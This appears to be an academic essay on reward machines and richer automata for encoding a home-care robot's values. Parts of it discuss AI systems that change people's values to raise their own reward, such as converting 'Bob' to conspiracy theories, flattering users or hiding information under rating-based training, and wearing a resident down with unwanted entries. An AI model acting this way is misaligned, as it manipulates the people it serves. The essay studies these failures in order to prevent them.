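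Evaluative labels are hard to avoid because they are so concise. Cullity considers someone who thinks that enjoyment is a reason only when it is not sadistic. That exception is too narrow, because people can also enjoy watching harm without malice, or enjoy pointless destruction. The only succinct way to cover all the exceptions seems to be to require that the enjoyment be innocuous or morally permissible. Roger Crisp, whom Cullity also discusses, argues that the ultimate reasons are ones like cruelty and dishonesty, which never switch between counting for and against an action. With labels like these, a reward machine would hardly need context, but only because the labelling function would already have taken it into account.

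There is still a good case for separating the labels from the automaton. A family can read a table with two states or eight, and an engineer can prove properties of it that hold however bad the labels are, such as that no sequence of alarms can lift a ban that applies in every machine state. People can also challenge how two rules are ranked when the ranking is written down. Dargasz suggests that an agent might justifiably push someone off the bridge to save a person who is drowning, and many people would disagree.

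The separation also helps engineers locate mistakes. If the robot walks in at the wrong moment, they can check the log to see whether the labelling function reported an alarm that never sounded or the machine gave the wrong reward for a correct label. They can also test "has she fallen?" against recordings of real falls, which is much easier than testing "should the robot go in?". Courts make a similar division when a jury decides whether force was reasonable and the law determines what follows. The law is still useful even though deciding what is "reasonable" requires judgement.

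The automaton may be the part that least needs inspection. Almost everyone agrees that safety outweighs privacy in a real emergency, but people disagree about whether a groan, a prank or a refusal of treatment counts as one. The labelling function decides this, not the automaton's transition table. If that function is a large neural network, the family can read the uncontroversial rule in the automaton's diagram but can't see why the network labelled something an emergency.

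Errors in the labelling function can also dominate the results. Suppose it checks the flat 1,000 times a day and wrongly reports an emergency in one check out of 1,000, or once a day. If a real emergency occurs every 200 weeks, the function will report about 1,400 false emergencies for each real one, even if the automaton processes every report correctly.

Dancy might say that none of this requires a table. He argues that we can, by and large, rely on people to do what is right without principles to guide them, according to a review of his book *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A family could likewise come to trust a labelling function because of its record. But a record covers only situations that have already arisen, and the worry here is about new ones.

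Separating the labels from the machine is useful to the extent that people who disagree about what the robot should do can still agree on which label applies. They would also disagree about when "real emergency" applies, but they could agree on "alarm pressed, and no reply within 30 seconds". A machine with the second label contains a decision that the family can read, argue about and change. However, that label would miss the emergency if a resident who has had a stroke manages to mumble a reply in time when the robot calls out.

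## Values that themselves change

A resident may want the robot kept out of her bedroom when she is 75 and not mind it there when she is 80, but the reward machine's transitions and rewards stay as the designer set them. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that such changes can be gradual or abrupt, and can have an external cause, an internal cause or no particular cause. Four kinds of change affect a reward machine differently: changes that follow a foreseen event, drift over time, changes whose cause has no event label, and changes that the robot itself brings about.

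### Changes that follow an event

Suppose the resident tells her family that if doctors ever diagnose her with dementia, safety should count for more even in ordinary times, with a weight of 0.6 against 0.4 for privacy. An unasked entry would then be worth +0.2 instead of −0.4. The designer adds the label "diagnosis" and doubles the machine's states from two to four, to record both whether an alarm is open and whether she has been diagnosed. The diagnosis then works like any other change of context, except that no label reverses it. One could also say that her values never changed, because she always thought privacy mattered less after a diagnosis, and the four-state machine would be the same.

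The designer still has to know which rewards to specify after the change. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences make this impossible. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes experiences that teach you what something is like and how much you value it, such as tasting durian for the first time, from those that also change your core preferences, such as becoming a parent. Paul (2019) uses the example of becoming a vampire. You can understand this only once you are one, so it is unclear how far you should trust the testimony of friends who have already turned.

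A couple expecting a baby can therefore give the designer the label "birth", but perhaps not the rewards that should follow it. A finite reward automaton with the right rewards may exist, but nobody can identify it in advance. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, also argue that many such transformations happen gradually, so there may not be a single day to label.

If the cause of a change in values has no label, every fixed machine fails, just as it fails to distinguish a prank from a fall. Suppose the resident stops caring about privacy after reading a novel, so the right reward for an entry is −0.4 before she reads it and +0.2 afterwards. The machine gives the same reward in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 0.3 in one of them.

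### Drift

Some values change as time passes, without any other event. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that adolescents give extra weight to novelty and social approval, and that older people increasingly prioritise meaningful relationships. Over shorter periods, people often plan to wait for a larger reward, then choose a smaller one when it comes within reach.

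To isolate the effect of time, suppose a machine with $n$ states receives one label, "tick", each day and nothing else. Like Minsky's computer with no new input, it must start to repeat itself within $n$ ticks. It can therefore match a drifting value exactly only if that value also ends in a repeating pattern, which may be a constant. If the pattern begins after $p$ days and repeats every $q$ days, $p + q$ states are enough to match the value.

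Suppose the resident's weight on privacy is $1/(1+t)$ after $t$ days with the robot, because she is getting used to it. The weight falls from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and never repeats, so no finite machine can match it exactly. But a machine with 100 states can stay within 0.01 of it forever. It outputs the exact weight for the first 99 days ($t = 0$ to $98$), then moves to a last state that always outputs 0. The true weight is 1/100 the next day and keeps falling, so the error never exceeds 0.01. If the last state outputs 0.01 instead, 50 states are enough, because the machine can move to that state once the weight reaches 1/50.

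Now suppose the weight starts at 0 and flips between 0 and 1 on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It is 1 on days 1 to 3, 0 on days 4 to 8, and 1 on days 9 to 15. Each stretch is two days longer than the one before, so eventually every stretch is longer than the machine's repeating cycle. Every state in the cycle then occurs both when the right output is 0 and when it is 1, and whatever number the machine outputs in that state is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. Because the stretches keep alternating, the long-run average error is at least 0.5, so no finite machine does better than one that always outputs one half.

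Unlike the second weight, the first approaches a limit. For any chosen margin, there is a day after which the weight stays within that margin of the limit, so a single final state can represent all its later values. People's values don't flip on square-numbered days, and getting used to a robot is probably much more like the first case. The second case also becomes easy if something outside the machine supplies a label for each flip, because two states are then enough.

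It is harder to tell whether someone's values are drifting at all. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They asked six of the questions twice in every session, and analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same question 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Models fitted to each session's answers also agreed less as the time between sessions grew, which suggests that some of the change was not random. Some people seemed to consider fewer factors over time, while others became harder to predict. A designer would want a machine to follow a considered change of mind but not a lapse of attention, and the choices alone are not enough to tell the two apart.

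### Changes that the robot causes

A machine can track someone's values perfectly and still give the robot an incentive to do something she would hate. Suppose the resident minds unasked entries until the robot has made ten of them, after which she is so used to them that each further entry gives a reward of +0.2. Eleven states are enough to count to ten, and the machine gives the right reward after every history. Ignoring alarms and discounting, the first ten entries give a total reward of −4, and the next twenty bring the total back to zero. If there is time for more than 30 entries, the robot gets more reward by entering until she stops minding than by staying out.

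Conversation can change people's judgements too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate on a nine-point scale how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to shift their rating, and four with one that avoided moral questions. When the first chatbot argued for stricter standards, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later they were 4.7. When it argued for leniency, they fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of the other acts hardly changed, and people found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

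The persuasive chatbot argued towards the middle of the scale unless a rating was already at the midpoint. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people repeat them, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation for the shift. Their title still overstates the findings, because someone's ratings of a few acts are not the same as their values, and views on how severely to punish the acts changed less consistently.

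Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) found in *Deflecting the Value Compass* that people's values shifted even when the chatbot wasn't trying to persuade them. In the study, 200 Americans wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision or promote any values. Immediately afterwards, these people gave personal interests more priority over social ones than people who had read a fixed AI-written text, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a questionnaire's scale. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task. Few families would want a machine to follow such a brief shift, but one that tracked a person's values from moment to moment would do so.

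### Carroll's model of changing rewards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, introduce a model for such cases, the dynamic reward Markov decision process. It adds to the environment state $s$ a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers everything in the person that affects how they evaluate events, including beliefs and moods. Both change together, with probability

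$$\mathcal{T}(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a),$$

so the agent's action can affect the person as well as the world. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta(s, a, s')$. Any of these functions can evaluate any step, even one at which the person was in a different cognitive state, so "maximise the reward" is an incomplete instruction until someone chooses which function to use.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to normal.

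| Action | Reward according to ordinary Bob | Reward according to conspiracy-theorist Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |

Suppose Bob starts out ordinary, and his cognitive state at each step determines the reward for that step. Doing nothing for three steps earns 30, but showing him conspiracy theories for three steps earns $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$. The best policy is therefore to convert him, although he objects at the start. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for deterministic cases with two reward functions and a change that cannot be undone. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than any policy can achieve without it, an agent with a long enough horizon will cause the change.

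A shorter horizon would protect Bob, but it makes other kinds of influence more attractive. Clickbait earns a high reward immediately but leaves users disillusioned later, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will choose it.

Serving the person's original values can also go wrong. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. An AI that maximises reward according to his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there even after he comes to hate it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment and find that each either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be useful.

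| Notion of alignment | Whose evaluation counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Pushes Derek into poetry, and keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
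| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI must not alter how their values develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person at each step, looking one step ahead | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state the person could reach, none of which may do worse than under inaction | Often allows only inaction |

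Common training methods resemble some of these objectives, under simplifying assumptions that Carroll and colleagues set out. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time resembles real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Such systems can therefore increase their reward by making users easier to please. Training a chatbot on ratings that people give after reading its answers resembles final reward, which can encourage flattery or hiding information. A developer might instead learn a user's preferences once and then optimise for them over many conversations, which resembles initial reward. If a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it may keep encouraging those patterns when the user would otherwise have begun to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

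Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably often recommend inaction in real situations. They accept that AI systems will influence people, and propose limits on that influence. One limit restricts conflict between a person's short-term wants and longer-term commitments. Another requires that the person, looking back at the end, would not strongly prefer a readily available alternative. This second limit has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would look back with approval. Their framework therefore also needs a separate limit on manipulation.

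### When the model becomes a reward machine

Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, remark that these decision processes "resemble reward machines". The two coincide if there are finitely many cognitive states, the initial one is known, and the event labels determine each change:

$$\theta' = \delta\big(\theta, L(s, a, s')\big).$$

Each cognitive state can then be a machine state that outputs the reward function $R_\theta$. For Bob, two states and two labels ("conspiracy shown" and "nothing shown") are enough. If conspiracy theories converted him only half the time, a label would also have to indicate whether he had been converted, and the system would need some way to detect that.

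This construction uses the reward function of the person's current state, so it implicitly adopts real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about adding $\theta$ to the environment state, which either amounts to choosing real-time reward or leaves the choice open. Other choices lead to different machines for the same Bob. Initial reward needs only one state, which keeps applying Bob's initial reward function even after he changes.

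Final reward needs much more memory. If the system shows conspiracy theories in $k$ of $H$ steps, the total it should receive at the end is

$$10(H - k) - 100k \quad \text{or} \quad 100k - 100(H - k),$$

depending on whether Bob ends up ordinary or a conspiracy theorist. The machine has to count $k$, which takes infinitely many states if the horizon has no limit. Carroll and colleagues prove that any of their objectives can become an ordinary reward problem if the state includes the whole history. But neither the history nor the number of states can settle which Bob should count.

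In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She resents nudges when she is tired but welcomes them once she has energy. The example has exactly the same rewards and transitions as Bob's, yet many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. A rule that uses only this mathematical structure can't do both, because it must treat the two cases the same way.

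### Weighing past, present and future selves

Philosophers have asked the same question about people's own decisions. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, describes considering whether to adopt a child. His current values might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. He proposes that such a person should decide as a group would, with their past, present and future selves as its members. In his proposal, each option's value is a weighted average of its value to each self.

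Once someone has fixed the weight each self gets, a finite machine can store the result for finitely many selves, but the AI's choice depends heavily on those weights. If Bob's two possible selves count equally, doing nothing is worth $(10 - 100)/2 = -45$ per step and showing conspiracy theories is worth $(-100 + 100)/2 = 0$, so the AI should convert him. Doing nothing is better only if ordinary Bob gets at least about 65% of the weight. The calculation also assumes that +100 means the same to both selves, although a conspiracy theorist may simply use bigger numbers. Carroll and colleagues add that if people reassess the weights at every decision, their plans may become inconsistent.

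Klassen and colleagues extend the idea to groups. In one example, an AI assistant books restaurants for five friends, and every ten visits it counts how often each friend has had their preferred type. The score is the product of all these counts, which treats each friend at each assessment as a separate person. They call the broader aim temporal pluralism, meaning that a system can reflect different people's values at different times when it cannot satisfy everyone at once.

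Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) describes a kind of change that weighing the interests of different selves does not obviously capture. A student who takes a music class because she wants to learn to love classical music does not yet fully value it, but Callard argues that she can be rational in working towards a value she only partly grasps. The student wants to become someone who loves the music, so her case differs from one in which two selves have competing interests.

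Carroll and colleagues concede that their model cannot directly express preferences about such changes, since $R_\theta$ evaluates what happens in the world and not the change from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. A reward machine can express them because its reward may depend on the machine's current state and the label that changes that state. The designer could reward a robot for helping the student to practise and penalise it for the tenth entry that wears the resident down, but would have to know which changes the person endorses.

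One might ask the person afterwards whether they approve of the influence on their values. Paul and Sunstein raised the problem that a nudge, a small change in how people encounter a choice, may win someone's approval only because it has changed their values. Pettigrew takes up this problem in a paper on nudges. Under the classification criteria in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI can disempower its users, a change of values is not distortion if the user has reflected on the AI's view, integrated it thoughtfully and feels that it authentically represents them. That is a sensible description of learning, but the AI's influence could also produce the feeling of authenticity.

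### Revising the machine from outside

A defender of reward machines can reply that they can be revised. If the resident changes, her family can change the table. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers and defines alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one way to make revision quick. An agent learns policies in advance for many possible trade-offs, and the appropriate one can be selected later if preferences change. Revision could also supply the rewards that the couple could not give before their baby was born, and correct the machine after a change that had no label.

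One objection to revising the machine as the resident's values change is that the revision rule becomes the real account of those values. Suppose the rule chooses among three tables with eight states each, needs two states of its own, and receives all its evidence as event labels. The tables and the rule together then form a single fixed reward machine with at most $3 \times 8 \times 2 = 48$ states. If the rule instead depends on the family's open-ended judgement, no fixed machine contains the resident's values, and the current table contains only what the family now believes about them.

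This objection refutes the claim that a fixed machine captures her values, but revision may still work well in practice. People don't consider a will defective because the person later changes it. The family does need to decide how readily to revise the table. Suppose they ask the resident the same question every month, and 10% of the time her answer doesn't reflect her settled view, which is within the range of inconsistency that Keswani and colleagues found. If one such answer is enough to change the table, the chance of at least one mistaken revision in a year is $1 - 0.9^{12}$, or about 72%. Requiring two such answers in a row reduces that chance to about 10%, but delays every genuine change by a month.

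Repeated revision does not remove the robot's influence either. Carroll and colleagues note that regular retraining may not fix lock-in, because a person the system has already changed may ask to stay that way. A resident who has got used to the robot's entries will tell her family that she doesn't mind them. Her family could compare this answer with what she said before the robot arrived, but if they always sided with the earlier answer, they would disregard even changes of mind that she had good reasons for.

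## Automata with more memory, and what they still leave out

More memory could answer only one of the three arguments against reward machines, the one from unlimited history. It cannot supply a label that the designer left out or reveal that a resident has changed her mind. Reward machines fail on rules about equal turns, debts and nested duties only because these rules need more states than the machines have. Researchers have designed several automata with extra memory, and a single counter is enough for some of these rules.

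### One counter

Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Reward Automata*, add one or more counters to a reward machine. Each counter holds a whole number that can grow without limit but never falls below zero. The machine cannot read the number. It can only apply a zero test, which shows whether the counter is at zero. For a machine with one counter at value $c$,

$$\delta(u, \sigma, Z(c)) = (u', m), \qquad Z(c) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c = 0 \\ 1 & \text{if } c > 0. \end{cases}$$

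The state $u$, the event label $\sigma$ and the zero test determine the next state $u'$, the reward, and a fixed number $m$, positive or negative, to add to the counter.

In one of Bester and colleagues' tasks, an agent walks around a grid of letters. It must visit A some number of times, which varies, then B once, then C as many times as it visited A. The machine has one state for counting up and one for counting down. On the sequence A, A, B, C, C, the counter goes from 0 to 1, 2, 2, 1 and back to 0, and the machine then ends the task with a reward of 1.

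The robot's debt of broken cups is even simpler, needing only one state and one counter. The label "cup broken" adds 1 to the counter. If the counter is above zero, "cup replaced" subtracts 1 from it and gives a reward of 1. Otherwise, it gives a reward of 0 and leaves the counter unchanged.

Equal turns takes three states:

| State | Counter | Who chooses | Next state | Change to counter | Reward |
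|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| level | 0 | A | A ahead | none | 0 |
| A ahead | any value | A | A ahead | +1 | 0 |
| A ahead | above 0 | B | A ahead | −1 | 0 |
| A ahead | 0 | B | level | none | 1 |

The rows for B are the mirror image. The counter stores the lead minus one because the machine applies the zero test before it changes the counter. If the counter stored the lead itself, the machine could not distinguish a lead of 1, which the other resident's next turn will cancel, from a lead of 2. Storing the lead minus one lets it give the right reward after every history, which no reward machine can do.

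### A stack

A stack can do everything one counter can, as Varricchione and colleagues show by adding a marker to the stack for each unit added to the counter and removing one for each unit subtracted. A stack can also store the order of events, which the maze task requires. At each move, a pushdown reward machine takes its current state, the event label and the top symbol on the stack. It returns the next state, a reward and a string of symbols to replace the top one.

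Suppose an agent goes up, up and right to reach the treasure. The stack now has "right" on top of two entries for "up". The agent must go left, which removes "right", and then down twice, which removes the others.

To choose its actions, an agent may need to know what is on the stack as well as where it is. With four directions, the number of possible stacks after up to 20 steps is

$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + \cdots + 4^{20} = 1{,}466{,}015{,}503{,}701.$$

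Varricchione and colleagues therefore also consider policies that use only the top $k$ symbols of the stack, while the machine keeps the whole stack to calculate rewards. For $k = 1$, the stack information used by the policy has only five possible values, an empty stack or one of four directions on top. This is enough in the maze because the next correct step on the way back depends only on the top symbol.

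They tested the difference in mazes of three sizes and compared the stack with counters that stored the path as a number in base 4.

| Agent | 5×5 | 10×10 | 20×20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, top symbol only | learned | learned | learned |
| Stack, all symbols | learned | failed | failed |
| Counters, ordinary training | learned | failed | failed |
| Counters, with extra training on imagined counter values | failed | failed | failed |

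The comparison puts the counters at a disadvantage. Each move can add only a fixed amount to a counter, so the number of moves needed to record one more step of the path grows exponentially with the path's length. Training episodes were also limited in real seconds, and the slow arithmetic probably used up that time. In the letter task, where the counter only has to count, the agent with imagined counter values did about as well as the one that used the top of the stack.

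An agent can also learn more easily with an explicit stack than with a neural network's own memory. In another test, an agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then, in reverse order, respond to whether each number was odd or even. On the larger of two maps, an agent that used the top of the stack learned to do this consistently, while one with a recurrent network and no stack made no progress.

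But an agent sometimes needs to see more than the top symbol. Varricchione and colleagues also built a task in which the stack holds between one and five symbols, each standing for a paint stain, and the agent must ask for the right amount of soap in a single request. Only the agent with access to all five symbols learned to do this optimally. A robot that shops once a month would have the same problem with broken cups, because it could tell from the top symbol that it owes a cup but not how many to buy.

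To check in advance whether $k$ symbols are enough, the designer can calculate the best policy for the full stack, then check whether situations that differ only below the top $k$ symbols always have the same value and the same best actions. In practice, the stack's height must be limited, because a computer can't check infinitely many stacks.

### Two counters and "any formal language"

A second counter makes a much larger difference than the first, because a machine with two counters can simulate any computer program, as Minsky showed in his 1967 book. In Bester and colleagues' office task, the agent collects a random number of letters, makes one coffee for each person who has mail, and delivers everything. It fails if it breaks a decoration or makes the wrong number of coffees. Two counters and three working states ("collect", "make coffee" and "deliver") are enough for any number of letters.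 A reward machine needs a separate state for each combination of subtask and counter values, so it grows with the largest number of letters allowed. Bester and colleagues needed an algorithm to generate these reward machines, and they note that the generated machines are hard to check for mistakes.

They conclude that their automata can model reward functions "expressible in any formal language". Taken literally, this is impossible. Every automaton has a finite description, so all of them can be put in one numbered list. Cantor's diagonal argument shows that no such list can cover every set of label sequences. Elsewhere they name a smaller class, the recursively enumerable languages. For each of these, some program eventually confirms each sequence that belongs to the language, but it may run forever on a sequence that does not.

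Even this class is too large, because an agent needs a reward at every step. Suppose the labels spell out a computer program, and the right reward is 1 if that program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program. An automaton could run the program and wait for it to stop, but if the program never stops, the agent never receives its 0 or reaches the next step.

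Bester and colleagues' learning algorithm also limits what the automaton can remember, because it moves the automaton only once for each step the agent takes. If an automaton has three states and two counters that change by at most 1 per move, it can be in at most $3 \times 21^2 = 1{,}323$ different conditions after 20 steps. But there are $4^{20}$, or about 1.1 trillion, ways to take 20 steps in four directions, so the automaton cannot remember which path the agent took. To do that, it needs silent moves, which change the counters between one event label and the next. The definition allows silent moves, but the counters can then exceed the limit that Bester and colleagues set for an episode, which is the number of steps multiplied by the largest increase in one move.

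An automaton with two counters and enough silent moves can compute any reward that a program can compute in finite time after every history. That includes every reward a robot could actually receive from its software, and is far more than debts or equal turns require.

### Numbers carried by events

A counter works well when events arrive one unit at a time. If the resident gives the robot £12.50 for shopping, a counting reward automaton needs a separate label for that sum, or a sequence of labels to encode it. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) avoids this by using a language designed for checking software while it runs, in which events can carry values. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that moves north by some distance must then move south by the same distance, and the specification stores the distance of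 the first move. The monitor's state is what remains of the specification. After the resident hands over the money, this might be "bring back goods and change worth £12.50".

In Donnelly and colleagues' main experiment, an agent saw a number $N$ from 1 to 10 and later had to visit the letter D that many times. With their method, the agent learned the task for every value, while counting reward automata failed whenever $N$ was above 3. The researchers had given the automata labels only for numbers up to 3, and they say that any other fixed limit would have caused the same problem. The experiment therefore shows the advantage of more flexible labels but provides little evidence about memory. The labels are also flexible only about the details of events that someone has already thought of.

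They also argue that counters handle thresholds badly. Suppose an agent visits A some number of times and must then go to C if it made fewer than $M$ visits, and otherwise to D. Because a zero test cannot compare a counter with $M$, they conclude that a counting reward automaton needs about $M$ states or counters, while their specification stays the same length. But the automaton can instead set its counter to $M$ at the start and subtract 1 at each visit until it reaches zero. The counter is then at zero exactly when the agent has made at least $M$ visits, so one counter and a handful of states are enough for any $M$ fixed in advance. A robot could likewise start asking at the door after a hundred false alarms without needing a hundred sets of states.

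The specification language's monitors can have infinitely many states. When they do, the usual guarantee that a learning algorithm will eventually find the best policy no longer applies. Donnelly and colleagues used only tasks whose monitors have finitely many states.

Other monitors store degrees instead of counts. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, give each statement a value between 0 and 1 and store the results in registers, which are memory cells for real numbers. If the instruction is "always keep the flat warm" and the warmth on three successive readings is 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the register stores the lowest value so far, which is 0.9, then 0.4, then 0.4 again. For an "eventually" instruction, it would store the highest. The number of states grows only in proportion to the length of the instruction.

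Graded rewards can help an agent learn because it receives some credit for partial success. On a task that involves swinging a pendulum upright, agents trained with these monitors achieved 72% of the goal on average, compared with 45% for monitors that report only true or false. In Adalat and Belardinelli's results, their monitors match or outperform the true-or-false kind in 11 of the 12 environments, although they say this holds in all 12. The exception is a small grid called Frozen Lake, where the true-or-false monitors did better, by 62% to 59%.

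Their method of combining the monitor with the world also has a gap, because it pairs each environment state with a monitor state but leaves out the contents of the registers. In the heating example, two histories can lead to the same pair with 0.4 in the register after one and 0.9 after the other. If the next reading is 0.8, the reward is 0.4 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. The reward is therefore not Markovian on these pairs, but their proof that the agent needs no further memory assumes that it is. Adding the registers to the pairs would fix the proof, but the agent would then have to learn over a continuous range of values.

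Their safety method needs no registers. Once the agent breaks a safety rule, the monitor gives a fixed penalty or zero at every later step, whatever the agent does. A reward machine can do this with one extra state. The method suits episodes that end at the first accident, but if a home-care robot broke a rule by walking in on the resident at breakfast, it would have no reason to behave well for the rest of the day.

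### What the extra memory buys

The equal-turns machine has three states, but the robot may need the counter's value as well as the state. Over three years of evenings, the two can combine in 2,191 ways, the same number the whiteboard needed, so the counter has not reduced how much there is to remember.

The number of possible memory contents grows quickly as memory becomes more complicated. Two counters that can each reach 100 have $101^2 = 10{,}201$ possible pairs of values, and a stack with at least two symbols can have exponentially many contents. For some tasks, this growth is unavoidable. Varricchione and colleagues consider sequences of zeros and ones that must repeat in reverse after a marker. By the history-class test, an automaton with any kind of memory must be in a different condition for each possible sequence just before the marker, since each requires a different continuation.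 There are $2^n$ sequences of length $n$, so counters must also take exponentially many combinations of values.

If an episode has a maximum length and the machine can make only a limited number of silent moves at each step, its counters and stack have a maximum size too. A reward machine with enough states can then give the same rewards. Counters and a stack still give the designer a shorter description, which doesn't have to change if the task gets longer. The equal-turns table would work unchanged for 30 years, but a reward machine built for three years would need new states.

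The agent's policy does not automatically carry over in the same way. A policy that learns a separate action for each counter value learns nothing about values that never arose in training. A policy that uses only the top of a stack is more likely to carry over, because longer tasks mostly involve symbols that already appeared in training. Varricchione and colleagues trained agents to make four deliveries and tested them on eight. Agents that learned subtasks separately eventually completed all eight consistently.

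### Checking what a machine will do

A family that revises the robot's rules will want to know whether the new machine ever behaves differently from the old one. A program can easily check this for reward machines. It starts both machines together, follows every label from each pair of states it reaches, and looks for a pair that gives different rewards. Two versions of the eight-state false-alarm machine have at most 64 pairs of states, so with six labels the program needs at most 384 comparisons. Two machines with 2,191 states each have about 4.8 million pairs, which a laptop can still handle.

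Checking whether two deterministic one-counter automata are equivalent remains manageable. Böhm, Göller and Jančar proved in 2013 that this problem is in the same low complexity class as checking two finite automata. The problem is much harder for deterministic pushdown automata, which have a stack. Nobody knew whether an algorithm could always decide equivalence for them, a famous open problem, until Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that one could. The known general methods have enormous worst-case running times.

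No algorithm can always decide whether two machines with two counters each are equivalent. For any computer program, we can build a two-counter machine that simulates part of the program's next step each time it receives a label. The machine gives a reward of 0 until the program stops, and 1 from then on. It is equivalent to a one-state machine that always gives 0 if and only if the program never stops. An algorithm that could always compare two such machines would therefore decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. What can be decided for Donnelly and colleagues' monitors is still an open question. The same argument applies if a specification can store two unlimited numbers at once and test each for zero.

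The result concerns machines in general. People can still prove many things about a particular machine, such as that a ban in every row of its table holds whatever its counters contain. But a designer who adds a second counter for convenience loses the guarantee that a program can find every difference between two versions of the machine. One counter per machine is usually enough to track debts or turns, and separate machines are easier to check than a combined one.

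Rules that are easier to read can also be harder to check. A person can understand three rows about who is ahead but would learn little from a table of 2,191 states, while a program can easily compare two such tables. A sensible designer could write the rules with a counter, set the counter's maximum for the period that matters, and let a program expand the rules into a finite machine for checking.

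### Rankings that no memory can express

Rewards of this kind cannot express some rankings of policies, no matter what computes them. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formalisms for stating an objective. For each of the $17 \times 17 = 289$ ordered pairs, they proved whether the first formalism can express every ranking that the second can.

They show that a reward machine's evaluation of policies must be continuous, meaning that a small change in the policy can change the expected return only slightly. Suppose the robot has promised to phone the resident's daughter, with no deadline, and phones each day with probability $p$ until it has done so. The robot will eventually phone with probability 1 if $p$ is above zero, however small, but will never phone if $p$ is zero. Someone who cares only about whether the call eventually happens ranks all positive values of $p$ equally and puts zero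 below them.

No reward machine can produce this ranking. If all positive values of $p$ have the same expected return, continuity forces $p = 0$ to have that return too. With a reward of 1 for the call and a discount factor of 0.9 per day, for example, the expected return is

$$\frac{p}{1 - 0.9(1 - p)},$$

which is 1 for $p = 1$, about 0.53 for $p = 0.1$ and about 0.09 for $p = 0.01$. It falls to 0 as $p$ does.

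Adding a counter or a stack makes no difference. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything after the first hundred days adds at most $0.9^{100}/(1 - 0.9)$, or about 0.0003, to the return. The expected total for the first hundred days varies continuously with $p$, and a longer initial period makes the remainder as small as we like, so the whole expected return also varies continuously with $p$. The same argument applies to any discounted rewards with fixed upper and lower limits, even if an arbitrary program calculates them. Reward machines also cannot express requirements on an endless sequence of events, such as the requirement that the boat eventually finish its race. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that linear temporal logic, a notation for statements with words like "always" and "eventually", can express them.

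Probably no one's values have this form. A daughter waiting for a call wants it this week, and would not be equally happy to get it in a thousand years. The discounted ranking is probably closer to what she cares about than the ranking that reward machines cannot express.

Thresholds on probability are more common in practice. Suppose a regulator accepts any lifting robot whose chance of dropping a resident is at most 1 in 10,000, and is indifferent to improvements beyond that. If a safe lift has a return of $a$ and a fall has a return of $b$, a policy with a risk $q$ of a fall has an expected return of

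$$(1 - q)a + qb.$$

Risks of zero and 1 in 10,000 are equally good only if $a$ equals $b$, but then a robot that drops everyone is just as good.

Subramani and colleagues prove that this kind of threshold cannot be expressed by any objective that assigns a number to each complete trajectory and ranks policies by its expected value. They also show that the total discounted reward from a reward machine is such a number. So is the total from a machine with counters or a stack. An objective can express a threshold if it applies a function to the expected return itself, such as one that equals 1 if the expected return is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. But this function scores the policy as a whole, and the score cannot be split into rewards for individual lifts. Their main analysis covers policies that depend only on the environment state, but these impossibility results also hold when policies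 can use memory, because the larger set of policies includes the smaller one.

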